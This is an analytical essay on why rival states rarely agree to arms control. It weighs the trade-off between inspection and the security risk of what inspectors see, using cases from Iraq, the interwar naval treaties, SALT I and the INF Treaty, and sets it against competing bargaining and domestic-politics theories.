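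Coe and Vaynman give two reasons why this rarely works so well. First, A may fear that the inspectorate will cover up what it finds, which lowers the effective chance of detection. If A had no other source of information and expected the inspectorate to suppress half its findings, that chance would be at most 0.5, just below the 0.53 that A needs. Second, B may fear that A's spies will join the inspectorate, which raises *s*.

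Neither fear has to disappear completely. If ordinary inspections would do harm at a rate of 1, an inspectorate that withheld about a quarter of the damaging information from A would lower *s* to 0.75, just low enough for a deal. But B has to believe in advance that the inspectorate will withhold this information, and B can't easily observe a leak. Daley therefore argues that trusting the inspector isn't enough, and wants the watched state to be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed.

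Negotiators already use simple versions of this idea, and Baker lists several from nuclear treaties. Hosts examine the inspectors' equipment on arrival and escort them throughout the visit. Cameras don't transmit live pictures abroad, and soft covers hide the shape of the warheads on a missile.

Physicists have tried to replace the trusted person with an instrument. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes a device that sends neutrons through two objects and shows whether they match, without recording data about either. The system is named after zero-knowledge proofs, which are used in cryptography to prove a claim while revealing nothing else. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies these proofs to records of warhead locations, so that a state could show its records comply with a treaty without disclosing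 how it operates its forces.

For more than fifty years, fear of leaks has kept governments from using any method of authenticating warheads. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) sets three tests for such methods: they must accept real warheads, reject fakes and reveal no secrets. It proposes measuring performance on the third test by how much an inspector learns. This measure would help B estimate something like *s* before signing, if B can specify which secrets matter and what A already knows.

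These methods work best on objects that a state has agreed to present. They can confirm that B dismantled a real warhead, but not that B has no others hidden in a tunnel. Inspectors would have to search the tunnel to establish that, and the search could also reveal information that makes B easier to attack.

### Better sensors

Better sensors help most when A can use them without B's permission. If satellites raised A's chance of unilateral detection from 0.3 to 0.54, a closed deal would become possible, and the danger of inspections would no longer matter. Satellites can also make inspections safer, because an inspector's visit to a base reveals less once commercial images show where the base is.

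When B has to agree to the sensor, improving it can make a deal harder to reach. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that the effect then depends on whether A can limit what the sensor collects and prove to B that it has done so. A host can control where a human inspector walks but not what the inspector notices or remembers. A fixed camera is easier to limit because both sides can agree on its resolution and where it points.

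Proof is harder with advanced equipment, because A may have to give away secrets about how a new sensor works to show that it records only what the treaty allows. An old, familiar instrument may therefore be more acceptable than a better one. Cryptography might eventually help too. *Sharing The Secret* (2026) describes a way to check a system's output, such as a bank's transactions, against a rule. The monitor learns only whether the system followed the rule, and the system's owner doesn't learn the rule.

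Technology also changes what B can hide. A needs to monitor more if B gets better at hiding banned weapons, but that monitoring is safer for B if it can also hide unrelated secrets better. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* predicts that most inventions will help B hide both, so the net effect is often unclear. It concludes that small satellites should make agreements more likely, and that drones should do so only if states use them from outside the rival's territory. Its assessment of AI monitoring is pessimistic, because the watched state can't tell what an algorithm might infer from the data.

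Daley describes how this can get worse over time. B worries about what A's analysts will infer, so it restricts the data. A becomes less certain that B is complying and asks for more access, which worries B further. B also has to consider what future software could extract from data A has already stored. In the model's terms, a new analytical tool may raise *t* and *s* together. If the tool raises *s* from 0.6 to 0.8, it improves A's monitoring but eliminates the last possible deal.

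## Checking the explanation against Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

If the model is right, rivals should agree without inspectors when each can watch the other well enough from outside, and agree with inspectors when the inspectors would learn little beyond whether the other side is complying. Otherwise they should not agree. Coe and Vaynman looked for this pattern in Iraq's dealings with the United States, in the arms talks between the world wars, and in two pairs of Cold War negotiations. They examined how well officials thought they could detect cheating and what they thought inspectors would see. These beliefs matter more than the facts, because a government that wrongly expects inspectors to help its enemies will still keep them out.

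### Iraq, 1990–2003

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and made the lifting of sanctions depend on Iraq's cooperation with inspectors. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), checked everything except the nuclear programme. Saddam Hussein had the weapons secretly destroyed that year, along with many of the records, so Iraq later had no good way to prove that it had destroyed them.

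Under the model, the conditions for a deal were about as bad as they could be. Iraq had made chemical and biological weapons and come close to building a nuclear weapon, and it still had the scientists, so it could have rearmed quickly. The United States had badly underestimated the nuclear programme before the war. Inspectors learned the full extent of the biological programme only after Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, defected in August 1995. Since spies and satellites had missed so much, a deal needed inspectors who could go almost anywhere.

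That included the Special Security Office, which was responsible both for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes and for protecting Saddam. Inspectors had to question its staff and search its buildings to confirm that the hiding had stopped, which would also show them how Saddam's bodyguards worked. The palaces raised a similar problem, because they were big enough to conceal weapons work and Saddam lived in them. Coe and Vaynman take most of this evidence from the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who studied captured Iraqi records. Saddam had good reason to worry, because the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow the regime, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

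Iraq's behaviour fits this fear fairly well. According to Coe and Vaynman, nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with Saddam's security, and on the tapes officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Most senior Americans took the obstruction as proof that Iraq had weapons to hide.

In 1998 the UN tried to make inspections of eight presidential sites safer for Saddam by creating a special group for them and sending diplomats along. The Heritage Foundation's *The Anatomy of Clinton's Failure in Iraq* objected that some of the diplomats might warn Baghdad of a visit. The arrangement that reassured Saddam thus made the inspections less convincing in Washington, as the trade-off would lead us to expect.

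In *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) finds a different reason in the recordings. Saddam came to believe the sanctions would stay whatever Iraq did. As early as August 1991 he complained that he had given up all his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. Iraqi officials therefore admitted only what they thought the inspectors already knew, since any new admission would give Washington another reason to punish them.

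Kamil's defection is a good test of this account, because Saddam suddenly had to assume that the inspectors would learn everything Kamil knew. Within days, Saddam's security service had listed those secrets. Officials moved boxes of hidden documents to Kamil's chicken farm, and one official hinted that the inspectors should look there. The disclosures were largely genuine, but they included biological weapons work that the UN had not suspected, so they made Iraq seem even more skilled at deception. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said openly that giving up the weapons would not be enough to end the sanctions.

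Coe and Vaynman argue that the United States could not credibly promise to leave the inspectors' discoveries unused, while Pauly argues that it could not credibly promise to lift the sanctions. Only the first problem is the transparency–security trade-off. If Pauly is right, there would have been no deal even if the inspectors had leaked nothing, because Iraq would have gained nothing by admitting them.

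The two explanations seem to fit different years. Until 1995 Iraq did have evidence of its old programmes to hide. It tore down its centrifuge laboratory and built a replica on the site that carried no detectable traces of enriched uranium. Coe and Vaynman's claim that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections for other reasons doesn't describe those years well. It fits better from 1996, when UNSCOM began to investigate the concealment itself and asked to see more palaces and military sites. Pauly agrees that the threat to Saddam's rule mattered late in the decade, especially after 1998, but thinks lost hope of sanctions relief best explains why Iraq ended cooperation in August 1998.

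Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, adds that Iraq's leaders also struggled to control their own subordinates. Koblentz and Pauly do both reject the once-standard explanation that Saddam kept up the appearance of having weapons in order to deter Iran.

Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003, because Iraq would have opened up and satisfied the Americans. This is doubtful. Saddam readmitted inspectors in November 2002, and their chief, Hans Blix, recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence for them. The United States invaded four months later. According to Pauly, George W. Bush said privately that month that American troops would enter Iraq even if Saddam left. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides historians into those who see the war as a response to weapons and terrorism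 and those who see it as an effort to extend American dominance. If the second school is right, even the most thorough inspections would not have prevented the war.

Coe and Vaynman cite the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country at modest cost after the invasion, as evidence that inspectors could have settled the question. The group did establish that Iraq had no weapons, but it worked under a military occupation with the old government gone, conditions that Saddam could never have accepted. Even then, its main report came out eighteen months after the war began.

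### Battleships, armies and aircraft between the wars

The great powers limited their battleships at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, with no inspections in either treaty. They also discussed limits on armies and air forces for more than a decade but agreed on none. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to what each government could see of the others' forces from outside.

A battleship took years to build, usually in the open. In 1932 the British Admiralty thought inspectors were unnecessary for counting ships or measuring guns, since "there can be no real doubt as to the facts". Spies might miss a ship slightly over its permitted tonnage, but the Admiralty thought it would readily detect any large excess. The French and the Americans took a similar view.

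Armies and air forces were much harder to count. A country with conscription could turn civilians into soldiers within weeks, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have helped. The British and French governments both believed that Allied supervision of Germany after 1919 had worked, but Germany had lost the war and had no say in the matter. The British were alarmed at the prospect of admitting inspectors themselves. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials feared that on-site inspections would show the Japanese too much about the defences of the Philippines.

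These papers were private, with no foreign audience to impress, so they are good evidence that the fear was real. But in them Britain worried most about France, which it had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to defend against a German attack. If the French saw how weak Britain was, they would stop relying on that promise. In the model, the danger is that the inspecting state will use what it learns to fight the inspected one, and nobody in London expected a war with France. Inspections could still have damaged British security by weakening French trust in Britain, but a model of two rivals leaves out that possibility.

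The naval record also poses a problem for the theory that rivals will agree if they can watch each other well enough. A British official wrote in 1921 that the Admiralty would soon hear of anyone building "a battleship or a submarine". Yet the Washington treaty put no limit on the number of submarines or cruisers. A conference in Geneva failed to agree on cruisers in 1927, but in 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan accepted limits on both submarines and cruisers. Spying on shipyards can't have improved much in those three years. Being able to count the ships was probably necessary for a naval treaty without inspectors, but when governments signed one depended on something else.

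Armies and aircraft raised difficulties besides inspection. France wanted Germany to remain weaker, while Germany demanded equal treatment and walked out of the disarmament conference in October 1933. They disagreed so much about what the limits should be that harmless inspections might not have been enough for an agreement. Coe and Vaynman checked one other explanation, that governments tried to restrict offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. They found little sign of it in the archives, partly because each government regarded the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

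### The Freeze and SALT I

The US government knew about the trade-off from early in the Cold War. In 1951 the CIA estimated what each side would learn from a general count of armed forces, including what it called "collateral" information unrelated to the count. It reached mixed conclusions about which side would gain more. It thought the Soviet Union would gain heavily from inspections of atomic research, while the United States would pick up more collateral information because Soviet society was so closed. In a 1959 proposal at the UN, the Soviet Union acknowledged the same problem. That year it also accepted on-site inspections in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to protect. Coe and Vaynman reasonably take this as a sign that Soviet leaders did not object to inspection as such.

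In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. A senior American official later said that the inspections were no more acceptable to Washington. American officials worried that checks on warheads would reveal how their missiles got past defences. They concluded that letting the Soviets inspect certain factories was against the national interest, and that they couldn't verify the freeze without such inspections.

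By 1972 satellites had improved enough for the United States to drop its demand for inspectors, and the two governments signed SALT I. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to the launch of American spy satellites, but the first of these returned pictures in 1960, so the change was in the satellites' quality. In their appendix they also date SALT I to 1979, the year of SALT II, which makes the gap between the two negotiations fifteen years instead of eight.

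The military balance also changed, which is a more serious difficulty. In 1964 a freeze would have left the Soviet Union far behind, as Coe and Vaynman concede in a footnote. By 1972 it had more land-based missile launchers than the United States, and a freeze suited it much better. During the earlier talks the Soviet Union had even proposed inspecting declared missiles and the factories that made them. It might therefore have refused the Freeze however well the Americans could verify it.

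The choice of what to limit is better evidence. SALT I limited silos and submarines, which satellites could count reliably. They could not reliably count missiles stored elsewhere. Soviet gains in the arms race don't explain why the treaty limited these launchers instead of the missiles, though they could explain why Moscow became willing to sign an agreement.

### The INF talks

The missiles in the INF talks were small and travelled on trucks, so satellites could easily lose track of them. One Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had the same first stage and looked much alike from outside. Any agreement would need inspectors, who would be working close to the SS-25, a missile the Soviet Union was keeping.

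According to Coe and Vaynman, the first round of talks failed because the United States wanted "anytime anywhere" inspections, which both sides came to see as too dangerous. The second succeeded because the Americans narrowed their demands and designed a sensor that could tell one missile from the other. The sensor used X-rays to measure the second stage through the closed canister. Soviet officials were wary of it and later complained that some of its images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

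The dates don't support this account very well. Coe and Vaynman's main source for the American demand in the first round is a newspaper article from March 1987. American negotiators proposed inspections and a "permanent presence" at key installations that same month, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. seeks on-site policing of N-missiles pact*. A negotiating history in the CIA's online reading room also dates the American verification provisions to early 1987. So the broad demand and the retreat from it both seem to have come mainly in the second round.

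The first round had broken down in November 1983, when the Soviet delegation left as American missiles were arriving in Western Europe. The two sides hadn't agreed how many missiles each could keep, so inspection terms seem unlikely to have been the main obstacle.

A comparison within 1987 is more convincing. In August the United States sharply cut the number of places it wanted to inspect. A State Department spokeswoman denied that this was a softening, but other officials told reporters that the old terms would have let Moscow spy on Western facilities unrelated to arms control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*. People inside the government had come to call the old plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that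 near-certainty about Soviet behaviour had begun to look like "a very expensive trade off". The Americans were backing away from their own demand despite some political damage, so the reason officials gave was probably more than an excuse.

Even here, the limit changed along with the inspections. In a September 1987 statement, Ronald Reagan said the goal had moved from reducing the missiles to a fixed level to eliminating them, with verification "tailored" to the new goal (Reagan Library, 1987). A total ban is easier to check in that a single missile proves a violation, but harder in that cheating is more tempting. If the first effect was larger, the Americans could have cut back their inspections even if Soviet spying had never worried them.

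The Soviet change of mind came earlier and had little to do with American sensors. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The civilian leaders overruled him. Several Soviet agencies had already concluded that the old fears were exaggerated, and Mikhail Gorbachev may have welcomed inspections as a way to learn what his own generals were doing. By the spring of 1987, Soviet negotiators were offering inspections inside missile factories, while the Americans were asking only to watch the gates. According to the National Security Archive (2019), which published documents from both sides, most of that year's proposals for still more intrusive inspections came from Moscow, though some may have been bluffs. In the final months, the United States often wanted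 to keep inspectors out, even though it was the more open society.

Other obstacles disappeared at about the same time. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nitze on INF Terminology*, Gorbachev had insisted that any deal include limits on Reagan's missile-defence programme, but he dropped this condition in 1987. Coe and Vaynman point out that arguments over verification continued after the other terms were settled. A negotiator also recalls verification being settled last, in an oral history published by ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections. This order doesn't show that verification caused the earlier failure, because negotiators often leave the details of inspection until they know what the inspectors will be looking for.

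The treaty let each side monitor one factory permanently and visit listed sites at short notice. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to Brookings (2016). The inspections still revealed some things the treaty didn't cover. The Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door* reported that American inspectors walking through a large base to reach one or two listed buildings would look carefully at the others.

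### Which comparisons isolate the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman's explanation fits all seven outcomes they discuss in detail: four failures (Iraq, armies and air forces, the Freeze and the first INF round) and three successes (the naval treaties, SALT I and the INF Treaty). Guessing each outcome by coin toss would get all seven right about once in 128 tries. But Coe and Vaynman already knew how each negotiation had ended when they chose the cases and judged how severe the trade-off had been.

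This could easily have influenced their judgements. They treat Britain's fear of revealing its empty stores as a severe trade-off, but they treat Akhromeyev's fear that inspectors would see the poor state of his divisions as a mild one, because the leadership thought the inspections would embarrass the army without changing the balance of power. That may be correct. But both militaries were trying to hide weakness, and it would be useful to know how someone who had read the documents without knowing the outcomes would have classified the two cases.

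The table lists what else differed in each comparison. It includes a comparison that Coe and Vaynman mention only in their appendix, between the nuclear tests that the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited and those it allowed.

| Comparison | What differed besides monitoring | How well it isolates the trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships and land or air forces, 1921–33 | The weapons, the countries involved, the quarrel over German equality | Poorly |
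| Freeze (1964) and SALT I (1972) | The Soviet Union caught up in missiles | Poorly, except for the choice to limit launchers |
| INF talks before and after 1985 | Soviet leaders, American deployments, the dispute over missile defence | Poorly |
| American INF proposals, March and August 1987 | A ceiling became a ban | Fairly well |
| Tests in the atmosphere and underground, 1963 | Fallout, and the military value of further tests | Best |

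In 1963 negotiators banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. They left out underground tests, because instruments could not always distinguish an explosion from an earthquake and Moscow regarded compulsory inspections as espionage. The same leaders were negotiating about the same weapons in the same month, so the difference in monitoring probably mattered a good deal. Underground tests may also have been left out because they produced little fallout to anger the public, and because weapons laboratories on both sides wanted to keep testing somewhere.

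The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allows a similar comparison within a single agreement. It gave inspectors extensive access to reactors and enrichment plants but no easy access to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Iran's fear that inspectors on the bases would identify targets for an attack.

Some of the security fears were surely excuses. Eduard Shevardnadze, Gorbachev's foreign minister, wrote that Soviet resistance to inspection was "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies", by which he seems to have meant the failings of particular officials. American demands could be insincere too. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2012), some members of the Reagan administration pressed for "anywhere, anytime" inspections because they wanted no treaty. The United States also sometimes proposed inspections it would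 not have accepted itself, confident that Moscow would refuse. A researcher who took such proposals at face value would overestimate how much monitoring the Americans needed. Saddam's recordings and the British cabinet papers are more reliable because the speakers weren't addressing their rivals.

Pauly's work on Iraq comes closest to a replication. It uses some of the same captured records as Koblentz but gives the trade-off a smaller role. Vaynman herself has since explained the INF Treaty mainly by each side's uncertainty about the other's politics, with the drawbacks of monitoring as a secondary factor.

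Coe and Vaynman chose cases from different periods, with different weapons and kinds of state, which is a sensible way to test whether the trade-off occurs outside the Cold War. It clearly does. They then argue that the trade-off is probably responsible for a substantial share of all failures to control arms, because a severe form of it arose in arms races that account for 40 percent of the world's military spending. That doesn't follow from three hand-picked settings, even if they account for much of the spending. To estimate the share, someone would have to find out how often arms control failed even though inspections would have been harmless or unnecessary, as with the cruisers in 1927.

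## Other explanations for rare agreements, and tests across many cases

The cruiser talks of 1927 failed even though each navy could count the others' ships from outside. Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. The transparency–security trade-off can't explain this failure. Scholars have offered other reasons why agreements are rare, some of which compete with the trade-off and some of which could operate alongside it.

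### Agreements that come too late

In *House of Cards* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray argued that arms control must fail because states hostile enough to need it are too hostile to agree to it. They can agree once their quarrel fades, but by then an agreement hardly matters. On this view, a state that arms in order to expand won't agree to give up the weapons it needs, and if it does, it will cheat.

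*Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, restates the case with examples going back to the naval treaties. After the 1972 ABM Treaty limited missile defences, the Soviet Union greatly increased the number and lethality of its warheads, although many American officials had expected the limits to slow the Soviet missile buildup. Many expected a new arms race when the United States left the treaty in 2002, but that same year it signed a treaty with Russia reducing both countries' long-range nuclear forces.

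Lippert's count is better evidence for Gray than these examples because it covers both good and bad periods. European governments made agreements about seven times as often when they were optimistic about peace as when they were not.

But some agreements came soon after confrontations. The superpowers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. Nixon signed SALT I in Moscow less than three weeks after ordering the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, which Soviet ships were using. A defender of Gray could answer that relations were already improving despite these events. That may be true, but if signing an agreement counts as proof of better relations, no agreement could contradict the theory. A fair test would measure hostility before the talks began, for instance by counting recent military disputes.

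Gray's theory also has trouble explaining why the same two governments limit one weapon and not another, which the trade-off does explain. In 1963, for example, Washington and Moscow were equally hostile over atmospheric and underground tests, yet of the two they banned only atmospheric tests.

Dodge claims that adversaries pursue their military programmes with minimal regard for what the United States does, which is a stronger claim than Gray's argument requires. It is hard to reconcile with the events of 1991, when Gorbachev responded within eight days to Bush's withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons.

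### The search for advantage

Perhaps governments don't want equal restraint. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) distinguishes three aims, each based on a theory of why wars happen. People who blame arms manufacturers and militarism want disarmament, those who blame weapons that reward a first strike want stability, and those who blame aggressive states want an advantage over them. A government that wants an advantage will look for terms that restrict its rival more than itself.

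Wanting an advantage doesn't by itself explain why agreements are rare. Two states can't both gain an advantage over each other, but they can still strike a bargain, just as two states that want the same territory can avoid a war. Suppose A and B are competing over something worth 100, and a race would cost each of them 5. If both expect A to end up with 60, A will accept anything above 55, and B will accept any division that leaves A with less than 65. They can settle on 60 for A and save the cost of the race. Disagreement about who would win can prevent this bargain. If each expects to win the race and end up with 60, each will demand more than 55, and no division satisfies both.

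Optimism about the treaty makes agreement more likely. Maurer notes that rivals may sign because each expects the agreement to favour it in the long run, or because each gains something different. In the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States got a 10-to-6 lead over Japan in battleships, while Japan got an American promise not to fortify bases in the western Pacific. A state may also sign because it has been tricked, or because a weak leader needs a treaty for domestic reasons.

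The ABM Treaty is Maurer's main case. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, and his deputy David Packard believed that American electronics would eventually produce far better missile defences than the Soviet Union could build. They wanted a system with twelve sites. But in August 1969 its first phase survived the Senate only on the vice-president's tie-breaking vote, so they began to support a strict limit, which would keep the Soviets from building more than Congress was willing to fund for the United States. When Congress seemed likely to fund more, the Pentagon asked for four American sites to one Soviet site, but the treaty allowed each side two.

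Officials who wanted stability had favoured banning missile defences altogether, partly because a ban on testing as well as deployment would be easier to verify. Laird and Packard preferred to keep testing, and accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating to do so. They also got a clause that allowed either country to withdraw. In Coe and Vaynman's model, rivals have to take the difficulty of monitoring as given. In this case, one side chose a limit that was harder to monitor, for reasons unrelated to what inspectors might see.

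The case shows that states with competitive motives can still reach an agreement. But Maurer chose a treaty that was signed, so the case can't show how often the search for advantage prevents agreement. If mutual optimism is the main obstacle, agreements should be especially rare when a weapon is new and nobody knows who will lead, and should become easier once the race has a clear leader or a stalemate.

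### What it costs to ratify a treaty

Other scholars think the obstacle to agreement lies inside governments. In *The Politics of Verification* (1999), Nancy Gallagher treats disputes about verification as largely disputes about whether to have the treaty. Opponents can always ask for more certainty than inspectors can provide, and better instruments won't satisfy someone who objects to the limit itself. This account fits well with the Reagan officials who demanded "anywhere, anytime" inspections because they wanted no treaty.

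Winning over sceptics can also require concessions. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *Hawks, Doves, and Arms Control*, start from the saying that only Nixon could go to China. The public believes a president known as a hawk who recommends arms reductions, while a dove has to persuade the public that the treaty is safe. A dove can do this by getting well-informed legislators to endorse it, usually in exchange for more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. Kreps and colleagues call this the "ratification premium". They conclude that doves don't necessarily fail more often, but have to make larger concessions to get the same support.

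Jimmy Carter approved a new long-range missile, the MX, shortly before signing SALT II, but the Senate never voted on the treaty. Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons laboratories and factories while the Senate considered New START, which passed by 71 votes to 26. Ronald Reagan, a famous hawk, had won Senate approval of the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5.

The premium can keep a leader from ever opening talks, and nobody records the missing agreement as a failure. Suppose that a hawk would have to pay 2 to ratify a treaty and a dove 7. Both would pursue a treaty that saves 10, but only the hawk would pursue one that saves 5. The premium also reduces what a treaty achieves, since some of the money saved on one weapon is spent on another.

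The difficulty of ratification explains few of the cases in which rivals have no treaty. Neither Saddam Hussein nor the Soviet Union, which refused inspections for decades, needed an independent legislature's approval. Most rivals without a treaty never signed one, so ratification could have stopped them only if their leaders expected to lose the vote. But ratification does explain some things the trade-off doesn't, such as why governments abandon treaties they have already negotiated, including the inspection terms.

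### Arming without a missed bargain

Two bargaining models suggest that an arms race without a treaty may not be a missed opportunity, although the theories discussed so far assume that it usually is.

In Fearon's model of accumulating arms, the level at which two equal states stop building depends on the head start, which is how much one can build before the other reacts. If an attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's arms and has a head start of three units, both stop at seven. If better satellites reduce the head start to one unit, they can stop at three. Better unilateral monitoring leads to fewer weapons without any agreement in this model, but to more agreements in Coe and Vaynman's. A researcher could compare the two predictions by checking whether rivals that became easier to watch signed more treaties or just bought fewer weapons.

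Fearon also considers a race between a state that wants only security and one that wants conquest. The state that wants conquest has no reason to build a large army it can't use, so the race can end peacefully once the security-seeking state has armed and the other hasn't. In his 2018 article, he adds that states also arm because weapons influence how they settle their other disputes. Two states that feel safe from attack may therefore keep buying weapons.

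In Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's 2014 model, the outcome depends on how much a weapon would shift power. If the shift is larger than the cost of a preventive war, and the rival can see the weapon being built, a state won't try to build it, because it would be attacked. If the shift is smaller than that cost, the rival's threat to attack isn't believable, and the state arms openly. War occurs only when the shift is large and the work can be hidden, which the United States feared was the case in Iraq. No treaty is needed when the threat of attack deters the state, and better monitoring wouldn't help when the state arms openly, since the rival already knows what is happening and has no good response.

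Coe and Vaynman avoid that last conclusion by allowing for responses less costly than war, such as counter-arming. This seems right for most arms races, but it means the trade-off matters most where a rival can respond at moderate cost.

### Uncertainty as an opening

Political scientists usually treat uncertainty about a rival as a cause of war and an obstacle to cooperation. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (February 2026) argues that this uncertainty can also make arms control possible.

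Suppose a rival is one of two types, strongly tempted to cheat or only weakly tempted. As Vaynman defines it, uncertainty is greatest when each type is equally likely. A government that is 90 percent sure its rival would cheat, or 90 percent sure it wouldn't, is fairly certain. New leaders, cabinet changes and public unrest can all make a government less certain, because it doesn't yet know whether or how they will change the rival's foreign policy.

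This invented example shows why movement from either end can produce an agreement. Restraint is worth 4 to the observing state if both sides comply, and no restraint is worth zero. If the rival cheats, the observer loses 8 with no monitoring, 4 with light monitoring such as self-reporting, and nothing with heavy monitoring, which catches the cheating at once. Light monitoring itself lowers the observer's payoff by 0.5 and heavy monitoring by 1.5, including the risk of exposing secrets.

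| Chance that the rival would cheat | Informal restraint | Light monitoring | Heavy monitoring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.1 | Informal restraint |
| 20% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.7 | Lightly monitored agreement |
| 50% | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Heavily monitored agreement |
| 90% | −6.8 | −3.7 | −1.1 | No restraint |

Two friendly states begin in the top row and see no need for a treaty. If upheaval raises the chance of cheating to 20 percent, they write an agreement with light reporting, which Vaynman calls hedging. Two enemies begin in the bottom row. If upheaval lowers the chance of cheating to 50 percent, they may risk an agreement, but only with heavy monitoring.

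In the same example, an upheaval that moves an enemy's estimate only from 90 to 70 percent changes nothing, and one that moves a friend's from 10 to 50 percent should produce heavy monitoring instead of light. If the security loss from heavy monitoring is 2.5 instead of 1.5, heavy monitoring is never the best choice, and enemies lose their route to agreement. The two theories are therefore compatible, since upheaval could explain why rivals agree in a particular year and the trade-off could explain why some rivals never would. In February 1988 George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, told colleagues that they would have to weigh the intrusiveness of inspections against their effect on American security, so at least one government was considering this trade-off.

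One could object that the enemies in the table agree because they become more hopeful, and that calling this "uncertainty" adds little. Gorbachev, for example, looked like a reformer. Vaynman replies that governments are bad at judging new leaders at the time, and that upheaval helps enemies reach agreements even when nobody can tell whether the new leader is better or worse. Soviet advisers who studied Reagan's troubles in late 1986 had reason to expect a less predictable United States, but no clear reason to expect a friendlier one.

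Egypt and Israel are a better test. Food riots shook Egypt in January 1977, and that spring Israelis elected Menachem Begin, whom many foreign observers regarded as a hardliner. Within two years the two countries had signed a peace treaty that demilitarised parts of the Sinai. If agreements depended only on good news about the other side, Begin's election should have made one less likely. Vaynman treats the treaty as a case of an enemy taking a risk after war. The Lahore Declaration of 1999 followed changes of government in both India and Pakistan and a modest thaw, and she treats it as a hedge. It didn't provide much security, since Pakistani and Indian troops were fighting at Kargil within months.

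Political upheaval can also hinder agreements, as it did in Iran. In 2009, after mass protests over a disputed election, Iran tentatively accepted a plan to swap its enriched uranium for reactor fuel. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's opponents at home attacked the plan, and Iran backed away from it. Iran reached an interim nuclear deal in 2013, after an election had replaced him. The protests may have made foreign governments less certain about Iran, but they also left its president less able to get a deal accepted at home.

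Research on other kinds of cooperation is mixed. Biffi and Winkler find that countries with more domestic uncertainty sign fewer trade agreements, and suggest that negotiators can't judge how much support a deal will have at home. Binghamton University describes a study by Cathy Xuanxuan Wu, Amanda Licht and Scott Wolford in which rivals test new leaders' willingness to fight, which can escalate a crisis. But according to PRI's *The leftovers* (2021), Robert Schub argues that the threat of a leadership change makes peace more likely in some situations. Arms control may differ from trade because monitoring can protect a government that guesses wrong about its partner, but these studies don't establish that.

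### Vaynman's statistical tests

Vaynman's 2014 thesis tested the theory on pairs of states observed over time, counting France–Germany and Germany–France as one pair. It measured upheaval by changes of leader or cabinet, and by demonstrations, riots and strikes. The analysis also included factors such as the balance of power, nuclear weapons and the costs of monitoring.

The simplest test uses logistic regression, or logit, to ask whether pairs with upheaval are more likely to sign an agreement. If *p* is the chance of signing, the model is

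ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × upheaval + other factors.

The term *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of signing, and upheaval multiplies those odds by the odds ratio, *e* raised to the power *b*₁.

A second set of tests examines what kind of agreement the pair signs. An ordered logit ranks the outcomes from no agreement to light monitoring to heavy monitoring. The generalised version that Vaynman uses lets upheaval have one effect on whether there is any agreement and another on whether monitoring is heavy. A multinomial logit drops the ranking and compares each kind of agreement with no agreement. The tests need this flexibility because the theory predicts that upheaval will affect friends and enemies differently.

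Vaynman found that both kinds of upheaval made an agreement more likely, and that their effect on monitoring depended on the states' earlier relationship, as predicted. The thesis abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, which matters for forecasting. Suppose a pair of states has a 0.5 percent chance of signing in a quiet year, and upheaval multiplies the odds by 1.5. The chance would rise to about 0.75 percent, or one extra agreement in every 400 years of upheaval. An effect that small could be statistically significant in a large dataset but useless for predicting what two particular rivals will do.

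The regressions are still stronger evidence than the case studies, because upheaval is so common. If each state has a 20 percent chance of a new leader or cabinet in any year, a given pair has about a 74 percent chance of at least one such change within three years. A new leader or cabinet would therefore often precede a treaty even if the two were unrelated. The regressions compare years with agreements to years without them, which the case studies mostly don't.

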